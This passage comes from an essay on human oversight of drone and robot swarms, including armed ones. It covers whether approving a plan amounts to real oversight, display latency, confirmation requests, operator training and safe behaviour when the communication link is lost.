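Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Commanders who approve a swarm's plan of attack are surely deciding on an attack, but how much they can feasibly verify depends on the time and information available.

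### Whether approving a plan is oversight

The OFFSET commanders often worked by starting prepared plans. One said this involved little work but caused great anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The interface offered no real way to change a plan when new information came in, so the commander could respond only by giving separate orders.

Approval achieves little if the operator has no time to examine the plan. Suppose a plan has 40 tasks, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous mistake, so the chance of at least one mistake is 33%. If the operator has time to check only ten randomly chosen tasks before approving the plan, and corrects any mistakes among them, the chance of a mistake in the 30 unchecked tasks is still 26%.

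Outdated information also weakens an operator's approval. If a display is 30 seconds behind and the drones fly at 10 metres per second, each drone may be 300 metres from where it appears. An operator who approves an attack using that display may be judging a situation that has since changed.

Approving a plan counts as meaningful oversight if the operator has enough time and information to find a serious mistake and can change or stop the plan before it causes harm. A military could test this by slipping flawed plans into rehearsals and counting how many the operators reject. The test should use plans from a system that is usually right, since people in laboratory experiments rejected fewer errors when the swarm was more reliable. If operators miss most of the flawed plans, their approval should not count as a safeguard.

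### Designing for the operator's limits

A swarm should request confirmation before it does something hard to undo, such as using force or flying close to people, and when conditions fall outside those it was tested in. Requests about routine moves would teach operators to approve without checking. The swarm should also group its requests, so that ten robots with the same fault produce one request.

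*AERoS* allows fewer than five robots to ask a trained person for help at once, and has each trained person monitor between 5 and 20 robots. These limits make sense for a crowded cloakroom, but a fifth robot in trouble can't ask for help, so it needs something safe to do while it waits.

The display should show how old its information is. For example, a drone that has been silent for 20 seconds could appear inside a circle that grows with the distance it may have flown. The display should also compare current conditions with those in which the swarm was tested. A message such as "gusts 28, tested to 20" would have given the OFFSET commander more useful information than a map of healthy-looking drones. Where a system mixes real and virtual robots, nobody should have to rely on small symbols to tell them apart.

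Training should include failures, such as a frozen display, a group of drones that all lose power, or a plan with a dangerous mistake. It should also include healthy swarms that look disordered, so that operators learn when to wait. Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes in virtual space before they risk lives. This is sensible as long as the simulator can reproduce the real system's failures. OFFSET's virtual robots could not block one another, so someone who trained only with them would have been unprepared for a crowded launch.

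The swarm should stop without waiting for an operator, who may be overloaded or cut off, when a delay would be dangerous, for example if a robot is about to cross a boundary or has lost track of its position. A ground robot can often halt where it is, but a drone has to hover, land or fly home, and 80 drones flying home at once could collide over the launch area. They need separate heights or staggered return times, and engineers should test the return as carefully as the mission.

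An armed swarm that loses its link should at least lose permission to start new attacks, even if the drones can still fly safely. When the link returns, an operator should have to see where the drones are and what has changed before giving that permission again.
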